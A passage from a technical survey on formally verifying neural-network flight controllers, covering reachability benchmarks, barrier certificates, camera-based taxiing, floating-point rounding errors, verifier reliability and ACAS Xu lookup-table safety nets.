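The rounded system has been proved safe for one range of the aircraft's own speed, from 305 to 366 metres per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. But those speeds, about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, are faster than airliners cruise. Just below that range, at 294 metres per second, a collision occurred with the original networks.

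Random simulation would probably have missed that collision. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking and found about seven collisions, all with the aircraft's own speed at or below 105 metres per second.

The method also used far less computing than an earlier forward analysis, which took 227 processor-hours to analyze a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, at a single pair of speeds. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the larger networks safe in 61 seconds, or about two processor-hours if all 128 processors were busy. But their method leaves out sensor errors and pilot delay, which the earlier one can account for.

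The counterexamples apply to networks from an early attempt to compress a prototype's lookup table, not to the fielded ACAS Xu system. But they show that networks can steer an aircraft into a collision even when several properties of their individual decisions have been proved.

### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, all with small networks of at most about a thousand neurons. These five involve aircraft or spacecraft:

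| Benchmark | State variables | Flight time | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Three tools found counterexamples in 2 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it in 3 to 7 s |
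| VerticalCAS (collision avoidance by climbing or descending) | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | 10 | Proved for slower initial descents; counterexamples for faster ones |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool solved it |

The quadrotor result shows that a proof with twelve state variables is possible, but only from a small set of starting states. Six of the variables start at exactly zero, and the other six vary by at most 0.4 metres or 0.4 metres per second either way. CROWN-Reach still had to split this set into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach succeeded only after making the ranges a hundred times narrower. The VerticalCAS results are also limited, because the pilot may choose between several accelerations at most steps but the tools checked only one, either the middle value or the worst.

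CORA's reachable set for spacecraft docking grew until it was useless, even though the problem has only four state variables and simulated flights appear to stay within the limits. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which is nonlinear in the state variables. It limits the spacecraft's total speed according to its straight-line distance from the target, and both are square roots of sums of squares. Frequent decisions also make the proof harder. In a pole-balancing benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and CORA finished the proof only after every starting range was cut to 40% of its original width.

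Training a controller to be easier to verify helps here, as it did with single networks. On a robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to check a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2 seconds to check one trained on whole sets of states. The tools solved essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them.

### Certificates

A certificate avoids following the aircraft step by step. It is a function that gives each state a number, chosen so that a condition on the number's rate of change guarantees safety for an unlimited time. For safety, engineers use a barrier function B. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, list three conditions:

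1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, its rate of change Ḃ is at least −α(B(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall while it is well above zero, but not once it reaches zero. An aircraft that starts with B ≥ 0 can therefore never enter an unsafe state.

For the sinking aircraft in the first section, with height h and sink rate w, a suitable function is B = h − w²/10. At a sink rate of 30 metres per second, B is zero at 90 metres, the height needed for a pull-up. During the pull-up, w falls by 5 every second, so Ḃ = −w + (2w/10) × 5 = 0 and B stays constant. If the network keeps the sink rate at 30 metres per second instead, Ḃ = −30. With α(B) = B, the third condition allows this only while B is at least 30, at a height of 120 metres or more. A network that still commands this descent at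 110 metres fails the test. The verifier has to check the command at every combination of height and sink rate, but it can check each decision separately.

A Lyapunov function similarly proves stability. It is zero at the desired flight condition and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every path, so the aircraft settles towards that condition. If its value starts below some level, it stays below that level, so the function can also show that the aircraft never leaves a region.

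Such a function is hard to find. No general method exists, and deciding whether even a simple nonlinear system is stable is strongly NP-hard. Engineers therefore often train a second neural network to act as the certificate. They penalise it for violating the conditions, use a verifier to search for states where it still violates them, and add those states to the training data.

The final check still has to cover every state. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that a simple grid needs about (L/c)^d points, where d is the number of state variables, c is the required precision and L limits how sharply the certificate and the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states. They propose instead checking the certificate during flight, only around the states the aircraft is about to reach.

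Better bounding has made the offline check much faster. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified six learned barrier functions on an ordinary desktop computer. One took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an older solver, dReal, which timed out on two others. But a network of the same size, with two layers of 64 units, took 2,147 seconds on another system and required about 3 million regions, so the system being controlled evidently mattered more than the size of the network. For systems with a control input, the paper's third condition is also weaker than the one above, because it requires only that a safe command exists at each state. A separate argument must show that the learned controller outputs a safe command.

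Work on Lyapunov functions has advanced in a similar way. *Hyperlyve* (2026) introduced an exact check for shallow ReLU networks in May, and a November paper on the same method, also called *Hyperlyve* (2026), extends it to deep ones. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports faster verification on graphics processors and tests on six systems. It also warns that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make verification intractable. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports the same obstacle for systems with random disturbances.

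Many of these methods adjust the controller and the certificate together until the proof succeeds, which doesn't suit an authority that receives a finished controller from a manufacturer. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, instead look for a region that the aircraft never leaves under the given controller. α,β-CROWN can check whether every state in a box is still in the box one control period later, but few boxes pass. For example, an aircraft at the lowest height in the box leaves it at once if it is still sinking. Song and colleagues train an invertible network to change the coordinates so that a box in the new coordinates, which is a curved region in the old ones, passes. They found a proven region for all 45 test systems, while a method adapted from earlier work found none.

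A quadrotor may still collide even if its safety certificate holds almost everywhere. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) describes a learned barrier function that met its condition on 99.1% of the tested region at hover and at least 99.9% away from hover. With the barrier alone, 5 of 576 runs ended in a collision. Adding a check and a braking manoeuvre prevented all five collisions, but neither addition had been certified.

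### Controllers that steer by camera

All of these methods need equations for everything in the control loop. A camera-based controller receives pixels, but no equation gives the exact image a camera will record from a given position. Engineers also can't easily define the set of all images that look like a runway.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with an image-generating network, as does one of the competition sets in the previous section. The controller, often called TaxiNet, uses a camera on the wing to steer a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and the formula φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ turns these into a steering angle φ.

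The team trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are p, θ and two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

The team then divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle and worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near an edge and pointing outwards, many of which probably cannot turn in time.

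The team simplified the problem considerably to make the proof feasible. The original colour images measured 200 × 360 pixels, and the controller's input was an 8 × 16 greyscale version (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*), which reduced each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. The team also replaced its first generator with a smaller imitation that the verifier could handle. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work.

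Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest of these. Because an exact match is unlikely, the proof may not, strictly speaking, cover even the training images.

Newer generators produce more faithful images with smaller networks. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a generator for the taxiing task that has 50,000 parameters and reproduced unseen simulator images better than the original generator, which had 2.76 million. The new generator's extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers.

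They tested their verification method on a car that brakes for an obstacle, which has only two state variables, distance and speed. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 of 10,000 starting cells undecided. With an existing greyscale image generator, the new method decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464, but it took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. With colour images and the new kind of generator, it decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and the team expects the full analysis to take about 3,600 hours. The team trained and tested its generators on simulated pictures, and no formal guarantee connects the generators' output to what a real camera would record.

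## What does a proof cost besides computing time?

Suppose a verifier has proved that a learned controller meets the barrier condition from the previous section, with B = h − w²/10, at every height h and sink rate w. The controller then never lets the aircraft sink too fast to pull up in the height it has left. Before this proof can count towards certification, engineers have to justify the property, compare the equations behind it with the real aircraft, allow for rounding in the flight computer, and give the certification authority reasons to trust the verifier. If they retrain the network, they need a new proof. Much of this work requires engineers' time and flight tests rather than computing time.

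### Writing the property

The barrier condition keeps h above zero, but someone has to decide where to measure h from. If h is the height above the ground directly below, the proof is correct but assumes flat ground, so an aircraft flying level towards a steep hillside can meet the condition almost until it hits the slope.

Even a clear rule takes work to formalise. Engineers at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to analyse a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder. The rule was to stay at least 2,000 metres apart, and they turned it into a query as follows:

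1. Keeping the distance depends on a whole encounter, so they asked about a single command instead. When the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, does the commanded turn bring them closer?
2. The rate at which the distance changes involves sines and cosines, which Marabou cannot handle. By assuming equal speeds, they reduced the condition to a linear comparison between the turn made in one second and the difference in heading.
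3. The aircraft can turn by at most 3 degrees per second, so at larger heading differences the command cannot change the answer. They left those cases out.
4. A sine also links three of the network's eight inputs, so they fixed one angle in each query.

Cofer (2023) reports in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but not always from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Boeing had already flown this network in an experiment with two aircraft.

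There is no accepted way to translate "fly sensibly in turbulence" into a formal requirement. An engineer could limit the height error, the load on the wings and the speed of control movements, but would have to justify each limit and choose the gusts for which it applies. A controller could still rock the aircraft from side to side without exceeding any limit. Cofer lists incomplete requirements among the main obstacles to approving neural networks, and considers camera-based perception the hardest case, partly for this reason.

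The specification language has also limited which properties engineers can state. Ladner and colleagues write that the competition's original format could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network. One example would be a rule that a closer intruder never produces a weaker turn. A new version, released in 2026, can express these properties.

### Checking the model against the aircraft

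The formula B = h − w²/10 assumes that a pull-up reduces the sink rate by 5 metres per second every second. If a heavily loaded aircraft can reduce it by only 4, levelling off from 30 metres per second takes 30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres of height instead of 90. A controller that waits until 90 metres, as the proof allows, would fly the aircraft into the ground at about 13 metres per second.

Engineers can repeat the proof with the weaker pull-up, using B = h − w²/8, but they need flight data to show that 4 is low enough. If 300 randomly chosen pull-ups all achieve at least 4, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% fall short, by the same arithmetic as in the first section. They can draw a stronger conclusion from knowledge of lift, weight and control limits, as engineers do for conventional autopilots, but that argument is separate from the proof.

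A more cautious limit needs less data to support it, but it keeps the aircraft higher than necessary. Wider allowances for gusts also enlarge the reachable sets, so the verifier may no longer find a proof.

### Rounding in the flight computer

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

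Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, never decreases as x grows if it is computed exactly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic its value drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to 15.000003.

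Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to build counterexamples to properties that a verifier, MIPVerify, had declared proved. The property was that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel may change by a small amount. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Take an image for which the verifier declares the property proved, and dim it until the verifier only just does so.
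2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the classifier closest to a different answer. The correct class now leads by a tiny margin.
3. Make random pixel changes of up to 0.0000002, keep those that reduce the margin when the real software runs the network, and repeat until the answer changes.

They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five software implementations of the networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest convolution method they tested, which also has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

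These images are artificial, and gusts are not chosen to exploit rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the danger in ordinary use. Murray tested a certifier that limits how fast a network's output can change, and found no false certificates for ordinary test images on three normally trained networks at the standard sizes of pixel change. Murray then added a million to every unit in one layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers magnified the rounding errors, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false.

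In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested missed this. A manufacturer is unlikely to sabotage its own controller, but an authority can't assume without checking that every supplier's network has small rounding errors.

Several repairs exist:

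- **Add a rounding allowance.** Murray's new certifier calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and demands a margin larger than that. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. However, it certifies only small changes around a single input, not the wide ranges in a flight property.
- **Use coarser numbers.** Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that every product is a multiple of a known amount. If the total error is less than half that amount, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it completely. Training such networks to perform well is a less developed field.
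- **Verify the program code.** Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

For a small controller, the allowance for rounding error should be modest. A typical unit in an ACAS Xu network adds 50 products, and 32-bit rounding changes the total by at most about three millionths of their combined size, although later layers can enlarge the error. Keeping the analysis matched to the onboard software is probably the greater burden, because a new compiler or processor may change the order in which the products are added.

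The file the verifier reads may also differ from the network that runs on the aircraft. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that some export tools record only the operations from one run, and that a mistake in preparing the inputs can result in a valid proof about the wrong calculation. In a 2021 project with Daedalean, EASA made it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move out of the development environment.

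### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers contain bugs too. In the 3,373 queries of the 2026 competition's main track, Ladner and colleagues counted the answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample: 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Such counts can miss errors because nobody knows the right answer to most queries in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

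DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs if they justify the method and state every assumption. Another supplement, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its task. There are five qualification levels, and level 1 is the strictest. A verifier that replaces other checks on DAL A or B software would probably need level 4. Collins Aerospace's *Case Introduction* (2019) predicts that formal methods will eliminate some testing, but not all.

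Qualifying α,β-CROWN directly would be awkward because it depends on the machine-learning library PyTorch, graphics-processor software and, for some queries, the commercial solver Gurobi. Its developers also keep changing it.

A simpler approach is to have the verifier output its proof, so that only a small program that checks the proof needs to be qualified. For the function g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) from the section on single networks, the proof could be "split at x = 0, and use the slope α = ½ when x is positive". Two short calculations then confirm that g never exceeds 0.6, even if the verifier has bugs. George and colleagues have built checks of this kind in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Ladner and colleagues give a longer-term goal of making such proofs compulsory in the competition.

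### Retraining

A proof about one set of weights does not apply to another, but the record of the old proof can shorten the new one. Suppose retraining changes g to 1.05·ReLU(x) − 2.1·ReLU(x − ½). The old split and slope now give an upper limit of 0.525, so the property still holds and the verifier does not need a new search. If the weights grow by 30% instead, the limit becomes 0.65 and the old record no longer proves the property, which is now false because the output at x = ½ is 0.65.

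In incremental re-verification, the verifier rechecks each old case with the new weights and splits a case further only if the check fails.

Engineers can also reuse the old result itself. The original g never exceeds 0.5, which is 0.1 below the limit, so any new network whose output differs from g by less than 0.1 throughout the region is also safe. Both methods suit small adjustments, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. A network retrained from a random start may have entirely different weights, in which case the old record may not save any work.

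The property and the aircraft model remain valid after the network is retrained, as long as the aircraft and its mission stay the same. Developing them takes the most human judgement, so proving the property for the retrained network should take far less labour than the first proof. The team must still repeat the rounding analysis and the tests on the flight computer.

### Recorded effort

The ACAS Xu and Boeing analyses report computing times but not engineering hours, so they do not show the full effort of verifying a learned flight controller. The best-known figure for verified software comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers spent about 20 person-years on the proof for 8,700 lines of C, including about 9 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Because people wrote that proof by hand, whereas a network verifier searches automatically, the figure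 is a better guide to the effort needed for the code around a network than for the network itself.

*Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions*, by Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues, directly compares a formal tool with General Electric's usual method on a much smaller component, a geofence monitor that detects when a drone leaves its permitted area. The tool checks requirements for errors and generates test cases. A General Electric engineer processed seven requirements for the monitor using both methods.

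| Work | Usual method | Formal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Seven requirements, before test cases | 5 hours | 18 hours |
| The same, with 30 test cases | 25 hours | 19 hours |
| Estimate for 50 requirements, with test cases | 179 hours | 87 hours |

Writing the requirements formally took more than three times as long, partly because the engineer was new to the method. The tool caught an undefined term that the usual software missed, and made up the extra time by generating the test cases in under a minute. These savings come from automatic testing and depend on requirements that can be written precisely, so they don't show that formally verifying a network would save time.

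The main aviation study of formal methods for neural networks is ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace that ended in 2023. It used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can provide evidence of a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models. The agency's summary gives no labour costs. EASA reports that ACAS Xu was chosen as one of three test cases for the follow-up project, MLEAP.

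An algorithm's design can also limit how much a proof covers. Longuet and Elouazzani (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, verified the small networks inside an algorithm at the aerospace company Thales. They could not verify the complete algorithm because its developers had not designed it for formal verification.

### AI-written proofs

AI can now do much of the proof-writing that made seL4 so expensive. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the rounding theory and write its proofs in Rocq, a program that checks proofs. Murray reviewed the definitions, assumptions and final theorem statements, and Rocq checked every step of the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), general-purpose language models wrote programs with machine-checked proofs for 82% of the specifications written in the language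 Dafny, 44% of those in Verus and 27% of those in Lean. Models have improved considerably since then.

Rounding analysis probably gains the most from AI-written proofs, since the proofs are long and a checker rejects any mistake. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a system that proves programs for graphics processors correct in 32-bit arithmetic. A small program translates the code into Lean, an automatic solver proves the easy parts, and an AI agent attempts the rest. The translator contains no AI, so engineers can inspect it and get the same translation every time.

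AI could also help with tool qualification by writing a proof checker and proving it correct, but the developer would still have to qualify the checker and convince the authority. Proving the underlying theory is not enough, because the program that applies it may still be unproved. Murray's certifier, for example, is a separate Python program with no proof of its own. After the network is retrained, general theorems about rounding still apply, so most of the remaining work is computing.

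People are still responsible for writing the property, although AI can help find mistakes. *New open tool*, a newsletter post, describes a program called claimcheck that has a language model translate a formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and then compares the two. This could reveal that a formula requires clearance only above the ground directly below when the engineer meant above all nearby terrain. It could not help if the engineer hadn't considered nearby hills when writing the requirement.

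Even when AI writes the proofs, engineers must still validate the aircraft model, because only measurements can show how quickly a loaded aircraft pulls up. There is also little evidence yet of savings in ordinary engineering teams. Collins Aerospace (2026) still lists scalability and tools designed for specialists among the barriers to formal methods. In research for DARPA, the company is studying whether generative AI can enable ordinary product engineers to build and maintain verified systems.

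## Can a network be checked at every input and its errors stored in a table?

One of the main difficulties in a proof is stating exactly what a learned controller should do. This difficulty is mostly absent in collision avoidance, because the designers of ACAS Xu had already calculated an advisory for each of a finite set of situations and stored the results in a lookup table. The table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and engineers use neural networks mainly to compress it. They can therefore run a network on every entry in the table and store the table's advisory wherever the two differ. They call a network with these corrections a safety net.

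A safety net falls between proving the network correct and monitoring the aircraft. It requires no general proof about the network, and in flight it checks only whether the current situation is listed as one where the network errs, not whether the aircraft is in danger.

### Building a safety net

ACAS Xu has five tables for horizontal manoeuvres, one for each previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes tables of about 90 million grid points each. The grid covers every combination of 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. For each grid point, the table holds the expected cost of every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest cost.

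Engineers build and use a safety net as follows:

1. Train a network on every grid point. They don't hold back any test data, because the network has to reproduce a known table, not generalise to new cases.
2. Run the trained network at every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each grid point where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is on the list, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

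The combined system then matches the table at every grid point. A badly trained network makes the list of stored errors longer but doesn't weaken this guarantee.

Engineers don't have to write a separate formal property, because the table is the requirement and is part of the published ACAS Xu standard. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops a certification argument for ACAS Xu, and Christensen and colleagues match the exhaustive comparison to EASA's objectives for learned components. If engineers run the comparison on the flight computer, it also covers that computer's rounding errors, as Jia and Rinard (2021) point out in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. After retraining the network, engineers run the comparison again and replace the list of errors.

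### Results for HCAS and VCAS

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published the first open-source safety nets. The team used HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer had created these simplified systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) because some of the real systems were not public.

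HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight times to closest approach. Each network receives the intruder's distance, bearing and heading. Speed is not an input because both aircraft always fly at 61 metres per second. The input grid for each network has 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points. VCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each receives the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time to closest approach, and its input grid has 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 points.

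Christensen and colleagues tried networks with two to seven hidden layers, 25 to 200 units per layer and three types of unit, and trained each version five times. ReLUs did best overall, and three to five layers of 50 to 100 units gave the best balance between errors and size. Small VCAS networks that learned only which advisory is best needed at most a tenth as many corrections as those that learned a score for every advisory. Christensen and colleagues suspect that some HCAS errors occur where an angle jumps from +180 to −180 degrees, and they suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump. Bak and Tran linked the same kind of jump to a simulated collision.

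The final safety nets have these sizes (1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes):

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network matches the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Complete safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| For comparison: all advisories at one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

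Both safety nets would fit in the 512 MB of memory on a current GE Aerospace flight management computer. On an ordinary processor, one took 20 microseconds per advisory on average and the other took 46, and the system needs only one advisory per second.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that the ACAS X table needs, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But the ACAS X table covers far more situations and stores costs as well as advisories. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison, since these safety nets output only an advisory, and it shows that both safety nets are larger than the tables they replace.

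For VCAS, the cause is inefficient storage. Each of its roughly 800,000 corrections takes about 280 bytes, mostly because of the search structure that holds them. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a simpler format with 17 bytes per correction would shrink the safety net to about 20 MiB. Numbering the grid points would cut this to 4 bytes per correction and the total to about 5 MiB. For HCAS, the networks alone take more memory than the plain list of advisories, so storing the corrections more efficiently can't make the safety net smaller than the list.

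### Compressing the table without a network

Most of the real table's size also comes from storing the costs. Its five parts have about 450 million grid points in total, and each point needs only 3 bits to record one of five advisories, so the advisories alone would take about 170 MB.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables much further with binary decision diagrams, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the situation in which branches that lead to the same answers are merged. Neighbouring grid points usually have the same advisory, so many branches merge. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the diagrams match the tables exactly without a network or corrections.

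However, ACAS Xu needs the costs when there are several intruders, because it combines the costs for each one before choosing an advisory. The diagrams therefore work only for a single intruder, as does a safety net whose networks learned only the best advisory.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the well-known ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables at 92% to 99% of grid points where the table gives "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of those where it requires a turn. The networks' developers trained them on an early prototype of the tables, so later changes to the tables may explain part of this gap. But in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, de Grancey and colleagues also found that their own networks became less accurate as the intruder got closer. Beyond about 3 kilometres, 95% of the table's advisories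 are "clear of conflict", compared with only 15% below 1.5 kilometres. A network can therefore have high average accuracy and still make many errors in dangerous encounters. A safety net corrects those errors, but it probably relies on its stored list in such encounters far more often than the average suggests.

### Situations between the grid points

Suppose the grid includes heights of 100 and 150 metres, and the network would give a dangerous output at 140. A comparison at the grid points would miss this. The rounding in step 4 prevents that output, because it changes 140 to 150 before the network receives it, so the network only receives inputs that have been checked.

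In 2021, Jia and Rinard proposed rounding a network's inputs to points on a grid and tested the method on networks similar to those of ACAS Xu. They ran a network with seven layers of 100 units at all 860,672 grid points in 0.87 seconds on one processor core. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network. Rounding added about 2% to the network's running time.

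With rounding, the aircraft may receive an advisory meant for a slightly different situation. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 12 kilometres away, this can move its apparent position by more than 900 metres, about six times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. This position error shrinks as the aircraft get closer, and Jia and Rinard cite simulations in which rounding to the nearest grid point gave effective advisories. But Christensen and colleagues note that the original systems interpolate between grid points. Matching the table at every grid point therefore does not show that rounding is as safe as interpolation.

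Damour and colleagues designed their earlier safety net to work without rounding. They divided the range of situations into boxes with grid points at the corners. A network passes in a box if every advisory it chooses there is one that the table gives for at least one corner. If the corners have "weak left" and "strong left", for example, either is acceptable throughout the box, but "clear of conflict" is not. The safety net stores the boxes in which the network fails.

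Each box is a verification query like those in the section on single networks. Damour and colleagues limited the number of boxes by assuming that the aircraft fly at the same height and at fixed speeds of 134 and 126 metres per second. They checked the remaining 304,000 boxes in two stages. DeepPoly, a fast bounding method, took about 15 minutes and left some boxes undecided. Reluplex and another exact solver, Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. According to Christensen and colleagues, the best networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. Storing the failed boxes took less than 1 MB.

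Covering every combination of speeds would require 121 times as many boxes, about 36.8 million. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months. Damour and colleagues argue that the speeds they fixed are usually the worst case, since slower aircraft usually get similar advisories. That is a reasonable basis for an experiment, but it leaves the network unverified at other speeds.

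### Is the table itself safe?

A safety net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its correct advisories. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* cites earlier work showing that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. The table's designers minimised expected cost under assumed probabilities for how aircraft move, which does not guarantee that every encounter ends safely.

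Boniol and colleagues tested the current tables against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the networks. The tables satisfy the "weak left" property for which Reluplex found a counterexample in one network, so a safety net based on these tables would correct such errors. But some entries break other properties. If the previous advisory was "weak right" or "strong right", the table does not always give "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved that property for only one network, so it may be too simple for the other cases. Someone with knowledge of flight operations has to decide whether the property or the table is wrong, so using a table does not avoid all of the verification work.

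Engineers can also test whether the table prevents collisions over a whole encounter. With some adaptation, Bak and Tran's backward search from collision states could check a safety net, because the search only needs to run the controller. Julian and Kochenderfer verified the original HCAS and VCAS networks over whole encounters under simplified assumptions, but a new network with different rounding needs its own analysis.

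### Larger tables and tasks without a table

HCAS and VCAS leave out much of what the ACAS X standards require. HCAS, for example, omits most aircraft speeds. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per network for ACAS Xu, about 22,000 times as many as for HCAS. For ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, they estimate about 130 million points per network, about 32 times as many as for VCAS.

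The comparison would still be quick, taking 10 to 20 minutes for 1.2 billion points at the speed Jia and Rinard achieved. Memory is the tighter limit. If 40 networks each had a grid of that size and needed corrections at 0.35% of the points, as in HCAS, the list would have about 170 million entries and take over 800 MB even at 5 bytes each. The actual ACAS Xu tables have a coarser grid. At the same error rate, their 450 million points would need a list of only about 8 MB. However, the error rate could be much higher because the networks would have to learn a more complicated set of advisories.

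Most flight-control tasks have no reference table. An engineer who trains a controller by reinforcement learning can score how well a flight went, but usually can't list the correct elevator movement for every state. An engineer who had a complete list would need the network only to save memory.

When a controller has few inputs, engineers can still round them to a grid and check a property at every grid point. For the sinking aircraft, a grid of 1,000 heights and 1,000 sink rates has only a million points. Engineers could check the barrier condition at each one, with a margin for the rounding, and store "pull up" wherever the network's command fails the check. But a grid over all twelve of an aircraft's state variables would be far too large to check, as it was for reachable sets. Even the 8 × 16 greyscale images in the taxiing experiment have about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions if each pixel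 has 256 levels.

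## How do a monitor and a fallback controller bound an unverified network?

When engineers can't check a network exhaustively, they can accept that it may sometimes give a dangerous command and make sure that a simpler fallback controller can still recover the aircraft. A runtime monitor calculates how close the aircraft is to the point where recovery would fail, and switches control to the fallback controller before the aircraft gets there.

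### The simplex architecture

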